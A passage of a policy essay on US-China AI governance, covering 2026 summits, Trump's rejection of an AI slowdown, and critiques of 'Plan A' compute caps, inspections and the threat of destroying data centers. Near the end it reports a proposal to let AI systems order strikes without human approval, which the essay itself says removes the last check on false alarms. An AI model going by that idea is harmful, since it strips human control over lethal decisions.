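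In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and McGuire expected this to be their only restraint on military uses of AI. They went somewhat further in November 2026. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should make all major military decisions, though neither side explained how this would work. The agreement doesn't limit anyone's compute, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a cap.

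### Would the United States slow down?

For now, the clearer refusal comes from Washington. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that the next day Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins." According to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit with China might not be possible.

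Later that month, Trump held a three-day summit with Xi. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also describes the agreement. But just after the summit, Trump compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In early October, he again rejected working with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

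Trump has a point about incentives. One of Plan A's authors likewise notes that the country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the country ahead. Without an agreement, America's advantage in compute would probably keep growing.

However, the United States wouldn't necessarily lose that advantage under a shared limit. If training runs or installed compute were frozen, it would keep its lead and could break out in about a seventh of the time China would need. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil or steal. This argument is weaker if China's progress depends mainly on its own research. It would also do little to persuade a president who thinks the danger is imaginary.

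Trump may change his position, or a later president may take a different one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to pace AI soon, but warns that they may choose a flawed method because nobody has worked out what pacing means in practice. Writing in September in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) saw little prospect of cooperation before a major incident.

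### Terms both countries could accept

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that even a shared fear of AI would not be enough for a deal. Plan A would let Chinese companies approach the frontier, which appeals to Beijing but not to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections can show whether each side is complying, but they can't make the terms acceptable to both sides.

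He also doubts that either government could do what Plan A asks. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and the Senate would have to approve a formal treaty. China is good at directing industry but poorly suited to independent audits and open disclosure of military work. Plan A itself reports its writers' individual estimates, which give it only a 3–15% chance of happening.

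Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as notifications about large data centers, inspections at declared civilian sites, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Governments could reverse these concessions, and the agreements would include outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal. This seems more realistic than a sudden grand bargain. But building trust would take time, and Barnett worries most that algorithms and chips will spread too far in the meantime.

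### The threat to destroy data centers

Plan A uses mutually assured compute destruction to discourage either country from leaving. Each can destroy or switch off the other's data centers, but the threat works only if a country notices the other's breakout in time. Davidson warns in his Forethought essay that by the 2030s a delay of several days could be too long, because the violator might already have copied its new models and algorithms elsewhere.

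Evidence of a dangerous AI advance might also be unclear. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but as the critical review of Plan A notes, recognising such an advance may depend on experts who disagree. A government might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could gain by destroying both countries' data centers in an unrelated conflict if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Friedman adds that exposed data centers could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

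The arrangement becomes even harder with three or more powers. If some of Europe's data centers were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States couldn't stop a European breakout without China's help.

Barnett argues that leaders who feared AI enough to restrain their own companies would probably fear it enough to punish a violation, which is the best reason to think governments would carry out the threat. Davidson replies that presidents change and public support may fade, while the economic cost of retaliation would be certain and immediate. He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable but remove the last chance to catch a false alarm.

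The encrypted permission messages in Plan A allow a milder response than bombing data centers. A government could withhold the messages for a few days while inspectors investigated, and then switch the other country's chips back on. Because this would harm both sides far less, violators would have more reason to expect it, unless they had already found a way to disable the switch.
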